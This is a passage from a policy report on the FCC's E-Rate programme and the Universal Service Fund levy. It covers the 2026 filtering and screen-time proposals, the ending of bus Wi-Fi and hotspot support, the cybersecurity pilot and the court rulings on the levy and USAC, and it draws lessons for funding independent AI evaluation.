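In June 2026 the FCC asked the public whether it should read the Act more broadly and whether it should attach new conditions to E-Rate. It now applies the filtering duty only to computers that a school or library owns, so a pupil's own phone can use the same Wi-Fi without a filter. Few children brought such devices to school when Congress passed the Act, and the FCC asked whether ownership should still matter. It could require a filter on the network, which would cover every device, or make schools keep pupils' own devices off the network.

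Other questions concern the amount of time that children spend on screens:

- Should schools have to limit screen time to receive E-Rate money, and would the FCC or the local school board set the limit?
- Should parents be able to withdraw their children from lessons that use screens?
- Should an adult have to supervise children whenever they use the network?
- Should E-Rate stop supporting preschool children, for whom it committed about $59 million in the 2025 funding year?

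The FCC's legal authority for some of this is doubtful. For example, the Act requires safety policies to address "unauthorized access", including hacking. The FCC asks whether the phrase might also cover a pupil who uses a computer for longer than the school's policy allows. That reading would be a considerable stretch, and since *Chevron* deference has ended, a court would not have to accept it.

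The agency also seems less willing than it was in 2001 to take certifications on trust. It notes that many schools copy their safety policies from templates, and asks whether these are good enough. It may collect and publish the policies, require more frequent public meetings, or reduce funding for schools that do not hold one. It also asks whether schools should have to document that pupils have completed online safety courses.

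Each of these changes would give schools more work, but the FCC does not propose to fund any of them. It asks what a network-level filter would cost and whether schools would need extra software to enforce screen limits. It also asks whether E-Rate already covers technology that distinguishes pupils' phones from school laptops, or whether schools would have to pay extra for it. Under the FCC's 2001 reading of the Act, it could not fund the filters themselves unless Congress changed the law.

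The commissioners voted two to one for the proposal. Carr, the chairman, supported it, noting that nearly all public schools now provide devices to students who need them, up from 23% in the 2019–2020 school year. According to NPR, he had called for ending E-Rate before he became chairman. Olivia Trusty also voted in favour. She said children's health should come first, but saw benefits in moderate use of digital tools and invited E-Rate's supporters to explain which needs were most pressing. Anna Gomez dissented, writing that "The FCC is not the nation's parent." She argued that teachers, families and local communities were better judges of how schools should use screens.

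School and library groups have mostly tried to save the subsidy. Funds For Learning reported that they first asked the FCC to hold a general inquiry instead of starting a formal rule change. CoSN, an association for school technology staff, warned that cuts would hurt poorer communities most because E-Rate gives them the largest discounts. Neenan (2026) reports in *Education Groups Continue Advocacy Push as FCC Reviews E-Rate* that one group was prepared to sue if the FCC reduced the funding. Some objections were to the safety conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC’s E-Rate Proposal Draws Early Pushback from Schools, Libraries* describes a filing in which the psychologist Rebecca Price Martin opposed tying E-Rate money to screen limits, network filters and parental opt-outs.

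The FCC set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for the last round of comments.

### Safety as a condition of the subsidy

The fund subsidises access, the law makes safety a condition of the subsidy, and the recipient pays for the safety measures. This costs the fund little. About 83,700 schools and 9,000 libraries received discounts in the year to June 2000. If each had spent a minute ticking the box, the national total would have been around 1,500 hours.

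E-Rate reaches nearly every public school. Trusty cited an estimate that 96% of them receive E-Rate support, while the NEA's *Save Internet Connectivity for Public Schools and Libraries* (2026), a campaign page from a national teachers' union, puts the share at 93%. Through E-Rate, Congress could require filters in these schools without creating a new inspectorate or choosing the filters itself. A school that pays for its own filter has more reason to look for a cheap one than a good one.

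A certificate shows only that a school says it has a filter. The FCC cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, in which teenagers reported seeing pornography during the school day, including on school-owned devices. Filters may still block most of what they should, but the FCC declined in 2001 to collect the figures that could have shown whether they do. A regulator would learn about as little from an AI company's promise that it tests its models if nobody looked at the tests.

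The cost also falls unevenly. Suppose a filter costs $5 per pupil per year, a figure chosen only for illustration. A school of 1,000 pupils would pay $25,000 over five years. If E-Rate covered filters at the Category Two discount, the bill would depend on how poor the school's pupils were:

| School's discount | Pays without E-Rate support | Would pay with E-Rate support |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $25,000 | $20,000 |
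| 85% | $25,000 | $3,750 |

Leaving filters out of the fund therefore costs the richer school $5,000 and the poorer one $21,250. If filters became eligible, the poorer school might not gain the full amount, because filters would use about an eighth of its Category Two budget and leave less for equipment. It would still be better off if it had not planned to spend the whole budget.

A condition attached to a subsidy also lasts only as long as the subsidy. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association for internet and telecoms companies, made this point to the FCC in defence of E-Rate. If the programme ended, pupils would still use their schools' networks, but E-Rate would no longer require schools to filter those networks. Many schools would probably keep their filters anyway, since parents would expect it. Some school boards already go further than federal law requires. In June 2026, the Los Angeles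 Unified School District banned screen time below second grade and limited it to an hour for second to fifth grade.

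## Devices, hotspots and cybersecurity: three attempts to fund more than the connection

E-Rate does not pay for laptops, but during the Covid-19 pandemic schools could buy them with money from the Emergency Connectivity Fund, which Congress created in 2021 and the FCC ran alongside E-Rate. To continue part of that support, the FCC later let E-Rate pay for Wi-Fi on school buses and for hotspots, small devices that turn a mobile signal into Wi-Fi, for pupils to use at home. It reversed both decisions in September 2025. In a separate pilot, it is spending up to $200 million of universal service money to learn what better cybersecurity would cost schools and which tools help.

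### Laptops and home internet from general revenue

The American Rescue Plan Act, a pandemic relief law, gave the Emergency Connectivity Fund $7.171 billion from general revenue. Telecoms carriers paid nothing towards it, so it had no effect on the contribution factor. Schools and libraries could use the money for laptops, tablets, hotspots, modems, routers and internet service. The law required the FCC to reimburse the full cost, up to a reasonable limit, so a school did not have to pay the 10% or more that it owes under E-Rate.

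In the earlier example of a school with 1,000 students, E-Rate paid about 26% of the school's five-year costs and nothing towards its $300,000 of laptops. If the emergency fund had bought all the laptops, the two programmes together would have paid about 57%. The school would still have had to pay for its technician and teacher training, which are neither equipment nor internet service.

Congress based the programme on E-Rate's law, telling the FCC to provide support under the same two paragraphs of section 254(h), but for use at "locations that include locations other than the school". Libraries got an equivalent provision. This wording became important when the FCC tried to do something similar without Congress.

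The American Library Association's *New rule enables access to tens of millions of dollars for library hotspot lending* (2024) cites an FCC figure of about 18 million students and 8 million broadband connections between 2021 and 2023. Dividing the whole appropriation by 18 million gives about $400 per student, but this is only a rough guide because the count refers to connections and the money also bought laptops.

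There is little evidence of what the purchases achieved. Carr supported the emergency fund, including its spending on buses, but he complained in 2023 that it had put more than $60 million (under 1% of the appropriation) into bus Wi-Fi without any count of the students who connected or record of how they used the connection. When the FCC ended E-Rate support for hotspots, it said there was no data on how much federal money had already gone into lending them. Carr wrote in his own statement that the little data available showed most such hotspots were "quickly lost or stolen", but the order gives no count of missing devices.

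The emergency fund covered only purchases made during the emergency, and it has since expired. In June 2026 the FCC proposed deleting the fund's rules. But the laptops will need replacing. If they last five years, a school that received 1,000 in 2021 would have to pay $300,000 for new ones in 2026, at the price in the earlier example.

### Wi-Fi on buses and hotspots at home

In October 2023 the FCC ruled that E-Rate could pay for Wi-Fi on school buses, starting with the 2024 funding year. Long bus rides were part of the argument for it. Gomez later cited an Arkansas survey, reported in 2014, in which the average ride took nearly 50 minutes each way and the longest took 2 hours and 47 minutes.

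The FCC added hotspots and their monthly service in July 2024, for the 2025 funding year. It pointed out that some pupils had no reliable connection at home and many families could not afford one. The Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal subsidy for household internet bills, had just run out of money. Both extensions drew on the telecoms levy.

The FCC (2024) described the hotspot rules as building on its experience with the emergency fund, and it set a budget for each school. USAC's *Wi-Fi Hotspot Eligibility Webinar* gives the formula for a school's budget over three years, before the discount:

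hotspot budget = number of students × 20% × discount rate × $630

Two schools with 1,000 students each show how this would have worked:

| School's discount | Hotspots | Budget | Fund pays | School pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | $100,800 | $80,640 | $20,160 |
| 20% | 40 | $25,200 | $5,040 | $20,160 |

The hotspot formula used a school's discount twice, first to calculate the number of hotspots and then to set the fund's share of the price. A poorer school with four times the discount of another school the same size could get 16 times as much money. Under Category Two, both schools would have the same budget and only the fund's share would differ, so the hotspot formula favored poor schools far more.

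Schools and libraries asked for fairly little. USAC expected demand of $19.25 million for the first year of bus Wi-Fi, according to the Benton Institute's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Fund Size Projections for Second Quarter 2025*. E-Rate Central (2025), a consultancy, counted 232 approved applications worth $12.2 million, of which USAC had paid out $4.7 million by late September 2025.

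Requests grew in the second year. Funds For Learning's *FY2025 Bus Wi-Fi and Hotspot Funding Still Pending* (2025) counted 446 applicants asking for about $50 million for buses and 813 asking for about $15 million for hotspots. Together, these requests made up about 2% of all E-Rate requests that year.

Carr objected that the hotspot rules had no cap on spending and no protection against higher phone bills. Each school had a budget, though, and E-Rate has an annual cap, which is why Gomez said the money would come from the existing E-Rate budget. But requests were well below that cap, so new spending could still raise the levy. If the fund had paid the full $65 million evenly over the year, the contribution factor in the fourth quarter of 2025 would have been only about 0.4 of a percentage point higher than 38.1%, adding 4 cents to the charge on $10 of interstate calls.

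On 30 September 2025 the commissioners voted two to one to end both subsidies. USAC had not yet approved any requests for hotspots, or any for bus Wi-Fi for the 2025 funding year, and the FCC told it to deny them all. The FCC let the 2024 bus awards stand, though E-Rate Central had feared that schools might have to repay them.

Some districts had already signed contracts for 2025 and had to pay the full price or cancel, according to *FCC Votes to End Biden-Era Wi-Fi Hot Spot Expansion*, a notice from AASA, the national association of school superintendents. One supplier of bus Wi-Fi, Mission Telecom, agreed to charge districts only their discounted share for the rest of the year. The FCC responded to complaints by saying that E-Rate commits money one year at a time and that listing a service as eligible does not guarantee funding for it.

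### Whether a service at home is a service to a school

The legal dispute was over a few words in section 254(h). One paragraph requires carriers to provide services "to elementary schools, secondary schools, and libraries" for educational purposes. Another directs the FCC to improve access "for" classrooms and libraries.

In 2024 the FCC reasoned that the school buys the hotspot service, so the carrier provides it to the school even if a pupil uses it at home. It also noted that Congress wrote "for" classrooms, not "in" or "at" them, and argued that homework supports classroom teaching. In the bus ruling it had already said that Congress never defined "classrooms", and that much teaching and learning now happens outside the school building.

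The FCC rejected all of this in *Addressing the Homework Gap through the E-Rate Program* (2025) and in a separate ruling on buses. It now interpreted "schools" as physical places, so a connection that a pupil uses at home is a service to a home, whoever pays for it. Under this reading, a service "for" classrooms must eventually carry information to a classroom. E-Rate can therefore pay for a switch in a separate data centre that serves classrooms, but not for a hotspot that a pupil uses at home.

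The emergency fund was probably the FCC's best evidence that E-Rate's paragraphs did not cover pupils' homes. Congress reused those paragraphs for the fund in 2021 and added express permission to support other locations, which would have been unnecessary if the paragraphs already covered homes. The FCC's reading is more natural, although Congress may only have wanted to remove doubt during an emergency.

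The FCC's reading of "schools" as buildings fits the statute less well. The definition Congress borrowed for E-Rate describes a school as something that provides education, which sounds more like an institution than a building. The same paragraph of section 254(h) also refers to the recipients as "such entities". The FCC answered that the institution buys the service and the building receives it. It added that people speak of buildings as providing things, and cited an air-quality report on a Massachusetts town hall that "provides services to the public".

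The two sides also disagreed about whether schools could ensure educational use. The FCC presumes that a use is educational only when it happens on school property, not on buses or in homes. The majority thought that a school official could hardly certify that a family would use a hotspot mainly for schoolwork. It also found no evidence in the 2023 ruling that schools could limit what pupils did online on the bus. Gomez replied that schools give borrowers a written policy requiring mainly educational use, and that the filtering rules apply too. A family's own connection need not have a filter.

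Gomez also relied on the FCC's power to designate "additional services" and on earlier exceptions. Since 2003, E-Rate could cover wireless service for bus drivers on the school run, librarians in mobile libraries and teachers on field trips. The majority in the FCC's bus ruling distinguished these cases because schools, like other employers, can control how their staff use work equipment. This explains why a teacher's use might be educational, but not how a phone on a field trip counts as a service to a school building.

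The FCC also had a practical worry that if E-Rate could pay for a pupil's connection at home, there would be no clear limit to what it could cover. Fifth Circuit judges had raised much the same concern in 1999. Even the 2024 rules drew a fairly arbitrary line, since they let E-Rate pay for mobile service to a hotspot but not to a laptop with its own mobile connection. Los Angeles Unified School District had asked the FCC to include those laptops, and the FCC refused in 2025.

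### The effect of losing deference

*Chevron* deference was still in force when the FCC adopted the bus ruling in 2023. *Loper Bright* ended it in June 2024, about a month before the FCC released its hotspot rules.

Maurine and Matthew Molak, a couple who opposed both subsidies, had already challenged the bus ruling in the Fifth Circuit, with support from Ted Cruz and six other senators. The same court had upheld subsidies for school internet access in 1999 only out of deference to the FCC, so the agency had good reason to worry. The judges heard the case in November 2024, then paused it in July 2025 while the FCC, under its new chairman, reconsidered. The Supreme Court had upheld the Universal Service Fund in June 2025, but E-Rate Central noted that this decision disposed of only one of the arguments against the bus ruling.

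*Carr Reins In FCC Overreach on School Wi-Fi*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, attributes the reversals to this change in the law. That seems only partly right. *Loper Bright* made it more likely that a court would strike the subsidies down, but no court had ruled on either subsidy. The FCC's majority also disliked them as policy. Carr argued that Wi-Fi on buses removed the supervision that keeps children safe, and that parents should decide when their children go online. A future commission could announce a different best reading of the law, but the courts would not have to defer to it either.

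Congress had shown some interest in deciding the question itself. In May 2025 the Senate passed a resolution to overturn the hotspot rules, but the resolution also needed to pass the House.

The majority faulted the 2023 commission for extending E-Rate to buses without its usual public comment process or a proper cost-benefit analysis. Gomez made a similar complaint about the two reversals. The FCC normally publishes drafts three weeks before a vote, but it added these items to the agenda without public drafts, hours before the deadline for meeting commissioners' offices.

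The hotspot dispute was more about where pupils used the service than what the fund bought, since E-Rate already paid for wireless access inside schools. A law for an AI evaluation fund could have the same problem. If it allowed payments for "services to independent examiners", it might cover a secure test environment at the examiner's office but leave unclear whether the fund could pay for an identical one inside the AI company, where the examiner may have to work.

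### The cybersecurity pilot

The FCC's Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program covers the advanced firewalls that E-Rate leaves out. It also covers endpoint protection, software that guards individual laptops and servers; identity tools, which check that users are who they claim to be, for example by asking for a code as well as a password; and monitoring services, which look for signs of a break-in.

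The FCC approved the cybersecurity pilot by three votes to two in June 2024 and capped it at $200 million over three years. It wanted to learn which equipment, services and tools would help schools protect themselves (Livesay, 2024, *FCC cyber grant pilot program for K-12 schools to collect metrics*). USAC runs the pilot with forms and procedures modelled on those of E-Rate and the emergency fund (USAC, *Cybersecurity Pilot Program*).

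The pilot's money comes from universal service funds that the FCC had collected but not used (THE Journal, *FCC Cybersecurity Pilot Participants Selected*, 2025). The FCC chose this source so that the pilot would not take money from E-Rate. The pilot still has a cost for those who pay the levy, because the FCC can also use leftover money to lower the levy, as it did with $100 million in the fourth quarter of 2025.

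Interest was far greater than the budget. The FCC counted 2,734 applications for $3.7 billion, according to THE Journal's *FCC Reports Strong Interest in Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2024). USAC's count was slightly different. The table uses its figures, from USAC's *Schools & Libraries Committee Briefing Book* (2025) and USAC (2026):

| Stage | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
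| First applications, by November 2024 | 2,729 | Over $3.8 billion |
| Participants selected, January 2025 | 707 | Up to $200 million |
| Detailed funding requests, by September 2025 | 716 | $153.4 million |
| Requests approved, by June 2026 | 595 | $102.7 million |
| Payments made, by June 2026 | – | $19.2 million |

The participants were 645 schools and districts, 50 libraries and 12 consortia. Applicants initially requested about 19 times the budget, but the FCC eventually committed only about half of that budget.

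E-Rate Central estimated that participants who withdrew by July 2025 had freed about $8 million, which the FCC planned to give to others. It put the number of participants at 690 that September. Other participants may have needed less than they first thought, or could not afford their share. The FCC (2024) had warned that participants would have to pay part of the cost and that $200 million could not meet all their needs.

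The original $3.8 billion was therefore a poor guide to what schools would buy. It averaged about $1.4 million per application, while the detailed requests averaged about $214,000. A better estimate might assume that all 2,729 applicants would have requested as much, on average, as the selected ones did. The total would then have been about $590 million, or just under $200 million a year. This estimate is still crude, because the budget limited what participants could request and the FCC did not choose them at random. But it suggests that covering the original applicants would add something like 6% to E-Rate's yearly requests, whereas the $3.8 billion figure would imply an increase of more than a third.

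The pilot pays for services as well as equipment, so a school can buy monitoring from a firm whose own analysts watch the network. The subsidy therefore covers some skilled labour, much as it does for managed Wi-Fi under E-Rate. But if the firm reports that somebody has stolen a teacher's password, the school still needs a person who can find out what the thief saw and decide whom to tell. Teachers also have to learn to use the new login system and recognise phishing emails. A school with no technician would probably get less from the same software than a school with a good one.

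Progress has been slow. The FCC made its first awards, for just over $18.7 million, on 17 December 2025, according to USAC's *Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2026). This was 18 months after it approved the pilot. By August 2026, USAC had processed every on-time application and was still paying invoices, according to its *E-Rate News Brief* (2026). Applicants who missed the deadline need a waiver from the FCC.

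The FCC has published what schools asked for, including individual products and prices. Funds For Learning found that the first release covered nearly 90% of participants. This is better than the record on bus Wi-Fi, where Carr could not find out how many students had connected. But prices do not show whether the tools stopped any attacks, and less than a fifth of the approved money had been paid by June 2026, so it was too early to tell.

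The pilot looks legally stronger than the hotspot subsidy, although the 2025 rulings did not address it. An advanced firewall protects a network inside a school, so it fits the view that services must go to school buildings. Endpoint protection on a laptop that a pupil takes home would be harder to defend. The FCC issued the pilot's first awards less than three months after it ended the other two subsidies, so the majority evidently saw no need to stop the pilot.

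### What each source of money made possible

The programmes differed most in who could decide what they bought:

| | Emergency Connectivity Fund | Bus Wi-Fi and hotspots | Cybersecurity pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | General revenue | Telecoms levy, through E-Rate | Telecoms levy, outside E-Rate |
| Who chose the new items | Congress | FCC | FCC |
| Spending limit | $7.171 billion | E-Rate's annual cap, plus a hotspot budget for each school | $200 million |
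| Position in late 2026 | Expired | Ineligible | Paying invoices |

Congress could pay for laptops at home because it passed a new law that funded them. The same law limited the programme to the emergency, so schools had to find another way to replace what it bought. The levy offered steadier funding, but it did not protect the bus and hotspot subsidies from a change of majority at the FCC. Steady funding is of little help to a school if the eligible costs can change during its contract.

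The pilot limited the money at risk while the FCC learned about costs. A small fund for AI evaluation could do the same by paying for a few dozen audits and publishing an itemised bill for each. It would have to move faster than the FCC did. AI companies can release several new models in 18 months, so a pilot that took that long to make its first award might pay to test systems no longer in use.

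## The US levy under strain: a shrinking base and two court cases

E-Rate and the other universal service programmes depend on a charge on telephone revenue, which has been shrinking. The FCC has maintained funding by raising the rate, which is projected to reach 48.3% in the first quarter of 2027. Opponents of the levy lost a challenge in the Supreme Court in 2025, but in October 2026 a federal appeals court agreed with them that the FCC had no authority to create the company that runs the fund.

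### Why the rate keeps rising

The first three rates below come from the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld the levy. The last comes from Neenan, who reported that it would be the third record in a row.

| Period | Contribution factor | Charge on $10 of interstate calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Under 4% | Under $0.40 |
| First quarter of 2022 | 25.2% | $2.52 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Nearly 37% | Nearly $3.70 |
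| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 38.1% | $3.81 |
| First quarter of 2027 (projected) | 48.3% | $4.83 |

The FCC extended the charge to internet-based calling in 2006, but carriers still pay nothing on their broadband revenue. The FCC has also used the fund to expand internet access, which it made a nationwide goal in 2011. Telephone customers therefore pay for broadband networks through a charge that broadband customers can largely avoid.

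The FCC's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 show how sensitive the factor is to revenue. The fund needed $2.153 billion and carriers expected revenue of $7.870 billion. If the fund's needs had stayed the same while revenue fell, the FCC's formula would have given these results:

| Fall in carriers' revenue | Revenue | Contribution factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.870 billion | 38.1% |
| 15% | $6.690 billion | 47.9% |
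| 30% | $5.509 billion | 64.8% |
| 45% | $4.329 billion | 100% |

A 15% fall in revenue would raise the factor almost to the rate projected for 2027. The factor rises faster than revenue falls, partly because the FCC first subtracts from revenue the amount to be collected, which does not shrink when people make fewer calls. At a factor of 100%, the charge on a call would equal its price.

Spending has also grown, but the justices disagreed about how much. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared the $7.4 billion that the fund charged carriers in 1999, adjusted for inflation, with $8.4 billion in 2024, an increase of about 14%. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, started from 1998, when the fund paid out $2.29 billion, and calculated that spending had nearly doubled by 2024 after inflation.

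Kagan's starting year is better for judging how the programmes grew once they were running, since the rural health programme did not accept applications until May 1998. Gorsuch replied that he wanted to measure growth since Congress passed the law. But even on his figures, the shrinking base explains most of the rise in the rate. If spending had doubled and the base had kept up with inflation, a 4% factor would have become about 8%, not 37%.

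Most carriers pass the charge on to their customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Gorsuch thought this helped explain why the industry had tolerated such growth. Carriers also have reasons to support the fund, since some receive subsidies from it and all gain from a larger network.

How much people pay toward the levy depends on what they buy from a phone company, not on their income or internet use. A higher charge may also give customers another reason to make fewer interstate calls, which would shrink the base further.

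### The Supreme Court upholds the levy

The non-profit Consumers' Research, along with a carrier and several consumers, asked the FCC to set the factor for early 2022 at zero instead of 25.2%. When the FCC refused, they went to court.

The challengers mainly argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may let an agency fill in the details of a law but must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The challengers said a law that raises money also needs a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate or total, and Section 254 has neither. They also argued that the FCC had handed government power to USAC, a private company, by routinely accepting its projections.

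In 2024 the full Fifth Circuit ruled for the challengers. It held that the two transfers of power were unconstitutional in combination, without deciding whether either was unconstitutional on its own. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling by six votes to three in June 2025.

Kagan rejected the demand for a numerical limit because the Court had twice refused, in 1928 and 1989, to create a special rule for taxes. She also pointed out that several financial regulators collect money under laws with no such limit. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, charges the regional Federal Reserve Banks enough to cover its estimated expenses. And a limit might restrain an agency very little. If Congress let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, the law would pass the challengers' test while leaving the agency free to do almost anything.

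The majority found a different limit in the word "sufficient". Section 254 requires contributions sufficient to support universal service, and Kagan read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum. For example, 500 pizzas would exceed a request for sufficient food for five people.

This works only if the law also limits what the money is for. Kagan found that it does, because the law names the people and institutions the fund may help and restricts the services it may support. A service must be affordable and essential to education, health or safety, and a substantial majority of residential customers must already have it.

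Under the law, the FCC must "consider" whether a service is essential and widely used. The FCC had said since 1997 that it must consider each criterion but that a service need not meet them all. Kagan read the law as requiring a service to meet every criterion, and the government's lawyer accepted this in court. This demanding reading of "consider" leaves the FCC with less freedom than it had claimed, but the levy survived partly because the majority read the statute so narrowly.

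The Court held that USAC only advises the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and can change its projections before setting the factor. The challengers called the FCC's approval a rubber stamp, but Kagan said it did not matter how often the FCC changed the figures as long as they had no effect without its approval. She also rejected the Fifth Circuit's theory that two lawful arrangements of this kind could be unlawful in combination.

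The Court did not decide whether the contributions are taxes or fees. The carriers' trade associations called them fees and the government assumed they were taxes, but the same constitutional test applied to both.

Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that "sufficient" is not a real ceiling when the FCC decides what universal service includes. He would have required Congress to set a tax rate, or perhaps a cap on the total. The fund has moved far from basic telephone service, which gives his objection some force. But the majority's restrictions on recipients and services would still rule out many programmes that a cap alone would allow.

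E-Rate's legal position is weaker than the result of the case suggests. For internet access and internal connections, the program relies on separate provisions of Section 254 that let the FCC support "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health providers. The FCC has used these provisions to fund services without applying the usual criteria. The majority said it had no occasion to decide whether the provisions gave the agency too much power, and Gorsuch thought challengers were still free to raise the question.

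### The ruling against USAC

Consumers' Research soon brought a new case against the 38.1% factor for the fourth quarter of 2025. One of its arguments relied on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which nobody had raised in the first case. The Act bars a federal agency from creating a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorises it. Gorsuch had noted in his dissent in the first case that the challengers had not challenged the FCC's statutory authority to delegate work to a private company. The law firm Wiley suggests in *If at First You Don't Succeed* that the dissent may have shown them what to argue next.

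The FCC told an association of carriers to set up USAC in 1997. On 15 October 2026 a panel of three Fifth Circuit judges held that creating USAC this way broke the 1945 law. Judge Clement wrote that the FCC had exceeded its authority by relying on USAC to set the factor. The court vacated the factor for that one quarter and sent the matter back to the agency.

*Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (Lide and Stokes, 2026) describes three sources of authority that the court rejected. One was the FCC's general power to act in support of its other duties. Another was Congress's decision to let the National Exchange Carrier Association administer the Lifeline programme. The FCC also cited Congress's use of USAC for two temporary programmes during the pandemic.

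The pandemic programmes may be the FCC's most appealing argument, because they show that Congress knew about USAC and was willing to use it. But the 1945 law requires specific authorisation for an agency to create a company, and giving work to an existing company is not quite the same as granting that authorisation.

POTs and PANs' *Courts Invalidate USAC* (2026), a post on a telecoms consultancy's blog, calls the ruling hard to understand because the FCC fully controls USAC. That control was a good answer to the 2025 constitutional challenge, which was about whether a private company had taken over the government's job. It helps much less under the 1945 law, because the more closely USAC follows the FCC's instructions, the more it looks like a corporation that the FCC created to act for it.

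The ruling directly affects only one quarter, but that quarter's levy was meant to raise more than $2 billion. Lide and Stokes see no reason the same argument would not apply to later quarters, and Consumers' Research has challenged every factor since the Supreme Court's decision. Carriers have to pay in the meantime.

On 30 November 2026 the FCC asked all 17 judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. Consumer groups and NTCA, which represents rural broadband companies, made similar requests. Neenan reported on 1 December that the panel's ruling was due to take formal effect the following week, and that the FCC had warned of immediate disruption to the fund. No decision on the requests had been reported by 5 December.

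Congress could solve this problem with a short law authorising USAC. The FCC might also try to prepare the projections itself, but USAC runs the rest of the fund's daily business, so replacing it quickly would be difficult.

Another complaint would remain. Consumers' Research's *Petition for Review* (2025) argued that the financial interests of USAC and the carriers violate the constitutional right to due process. Most of USAC's directors represent the telecoms industry or groups that benefit from the programmes, such as schools and libraries. The Fifth Circuit did not need to decide whether this arrangement was lawful.

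### Where else the money could come from

A legal victory for the FCC would not stop the base from shrinking. Neenan (2026), in *USF Working Group ‘Getting Closer and Closer’ to Discussion Draft*, reported in October that a bipartisan group from both houses of Congress was making progress on a bill to update the fund.

One option is to charge for broadband. Miller (2026), in *Americans could face $100 hike in internet bills*, reported for Fox News that a draft by two members of the group, Senators Deb Fischer and Ben Ray Luján, would charge households and businesses that have broadband. According to Miller's source, this could add up to $100 to internet bills. The draft would also increase the charge on mobile phones and put no cap on the fund's spending. Fischer refused to discuss what she called gossip about an unfiled bill, and Luján's office said the group was still considering its options.

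The argument for charging broadband is that it would spread the cost over a service that the fund already supports. Suppose broadband revenue made the base four times as large as in the fourth quarter of 2025 and the fund's needs stayed the same. The factor would fall from 38.1% to about 9.5%. Two households might then pay these amounts each month:

| Monthly spending | Charge now | Charge with the larger base |
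|---|---|---|
| $10 on interstate calls, $60 on broadband | $3.81 | $6.65 |
| $20 on interstate calls, no broadband | $7.62 | $1.90 |

Internet users would pay part of the bill that telephone users pay now, though households as a whole would not necessarily pay more. If the charge were a flat fee per connection instead of a percentage of revenue, it would be a larger share of the price of a cheap internet plan than of an expensive one.

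Sheehan (2026) reported in *Citizen Outreach Among Dozens of Groups Urging Congress to Reject Broadband Taxes* that dozens of conservative and free-market groups have urged Congress to reject such charges. The objection to higher internet bills is reasonable, particularly because one aim of the fund is to make communications affordable. But customers already pay the cost through their phone bills, so it would be more convincing as an objection to the size of the fund.

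A second option is to charge companies that make heavy use of broadband networks. Keith (2026), in *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook*, reported that former FCC officials and broadband advocates had discussed charging cloud providers and hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Some of these data centres are used to train and run AI systems, but the money would pay for universal service, not for testing AI.

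Supporters can argue that these companies depend on the networks and that their business is growing, unlike long-distance telephony. But heavy use is difficult to define, because a company might send huge amounts of data between its own buildings and very little to the public, while a video service does the opposite. Cloud companies could also pass the charge on to their customers, including the schools that the fund is meant to help.

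The FCC probably could not make this change alone. Section 254 lets the agency charge providers of interstate telecommunications when the public interest requires it, but a company that only uses the network is not obviously a provider. Congress would have to write a new definition.

Some Republicans oppose any new source of money until the programmes are changed. *Prominent Republicans Continue to Question USF's Future without Reforms* (Hearn, 2026) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a former chair of the House committee responsible for telecoms, wanted an overhaul first. A larger base would make it easier to keep paying for programmes that no longer work well. But the rate will probably keep rising while Congress debates the overhaul. If carriers' revenue fell by 15% from its level in late 2025, the fund would have to cut spending by about $1.3 billion a year, around half of what E-Rate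 spends, to keep the rate at 38.1%.

Some of the levy's critics in Congress prefer general revenue, which would avoid the problem of the shrinking base and spread the cost across taxpayers instead of telephone customers. The objection is that schools and rural carriers need to know that the money will be there next year, which general revenue does not guarantee. The federal subsidy for household internet bills ran out of money in 2024, and the Emergency Connectivity Fund has expired.

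General revenue seems fairer if Congress is willing to commit the money for several years at a time. Otherwise, a broadband charge would be more dependable, and it would be easier to define than a charge on heavy users.

### What a new levy should fix in law

An AI evaluation levy could avoid some of these disputes if Congress settled a few matters when it created the charge.

A law creating an AI safety levy should name the work it funds, such as independent testing of specified kinds of AI system, and say who may be paid to do it. The Supreme Court accepted a levy without a fixed rate because it found limits on both the services and the recipients. A law that told an agency to collect whatever was sufficient for "AI safety" might not limit either enough. The drafters would need to take particular care if the regulator were an independent agency like the FCC. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who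 joined the majority, wrote separately that giving such power to an independent agency raises more constitutional doubt than giving it to the president or an ordinary executive agency.

Congress should also name the administrator or expressly authorise an agency to create one. Kalkar and colleagues want a separate fund administrator, but an agency that set one up as a corporation without specific permission could repeat the FCC's mistake. The law should also cover the board, because AI companies would benefit from low charges and lenient examiners, while examiners paid by the fund would benefit from more examinations.

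After the 2025 decision, the Constitution does not require a numerical ceiling, but one would address much of the dissent and let companies know the most they might owe. But if Congress had capped the telecoms factor at 25%, the fund would have collected about $1.4 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, roughly a third less than it needed. A law with a ceiling should therefore specify which work the fund must pay for first when money is short.

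The base is harder to get right, because it should grow with the cost of the work. A charge on the computing power used to train AI models could raise less if companies shifted computing from training models to running them, even though more systems in use would mean more monitoring. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed charge on capital spending could raise less once companies finished building data centres. Revenue from AI services might follow use more closely, but a company that includes AI in a search engine or an office package would have to decide how much of the price to count as AI revenue.

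Congress could let the regulator revise the base within stated limits. Section 254 gave the FCC some room to do this, which helped it add internet-based calling to the base when customers began leaving ordinary telephone lines. A similar provision for AI could name which kinds of companies must pay and let the regulator change how it measures their activity.

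## European Union: what telecoms companies can be charged for and what public budgets must carry

The European Union has no common universal service fund. Each of its 27 member states decides whether to make telecoms companies share the cost of basic services, and EU law limits what these companies' contributions may pay for. The contributions can help pay for a poor family's home internet connection or special equipment for a deaf customer, but public budgets have to cover a school's laptops, learning software and teacher training.

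### What companies may have to provide

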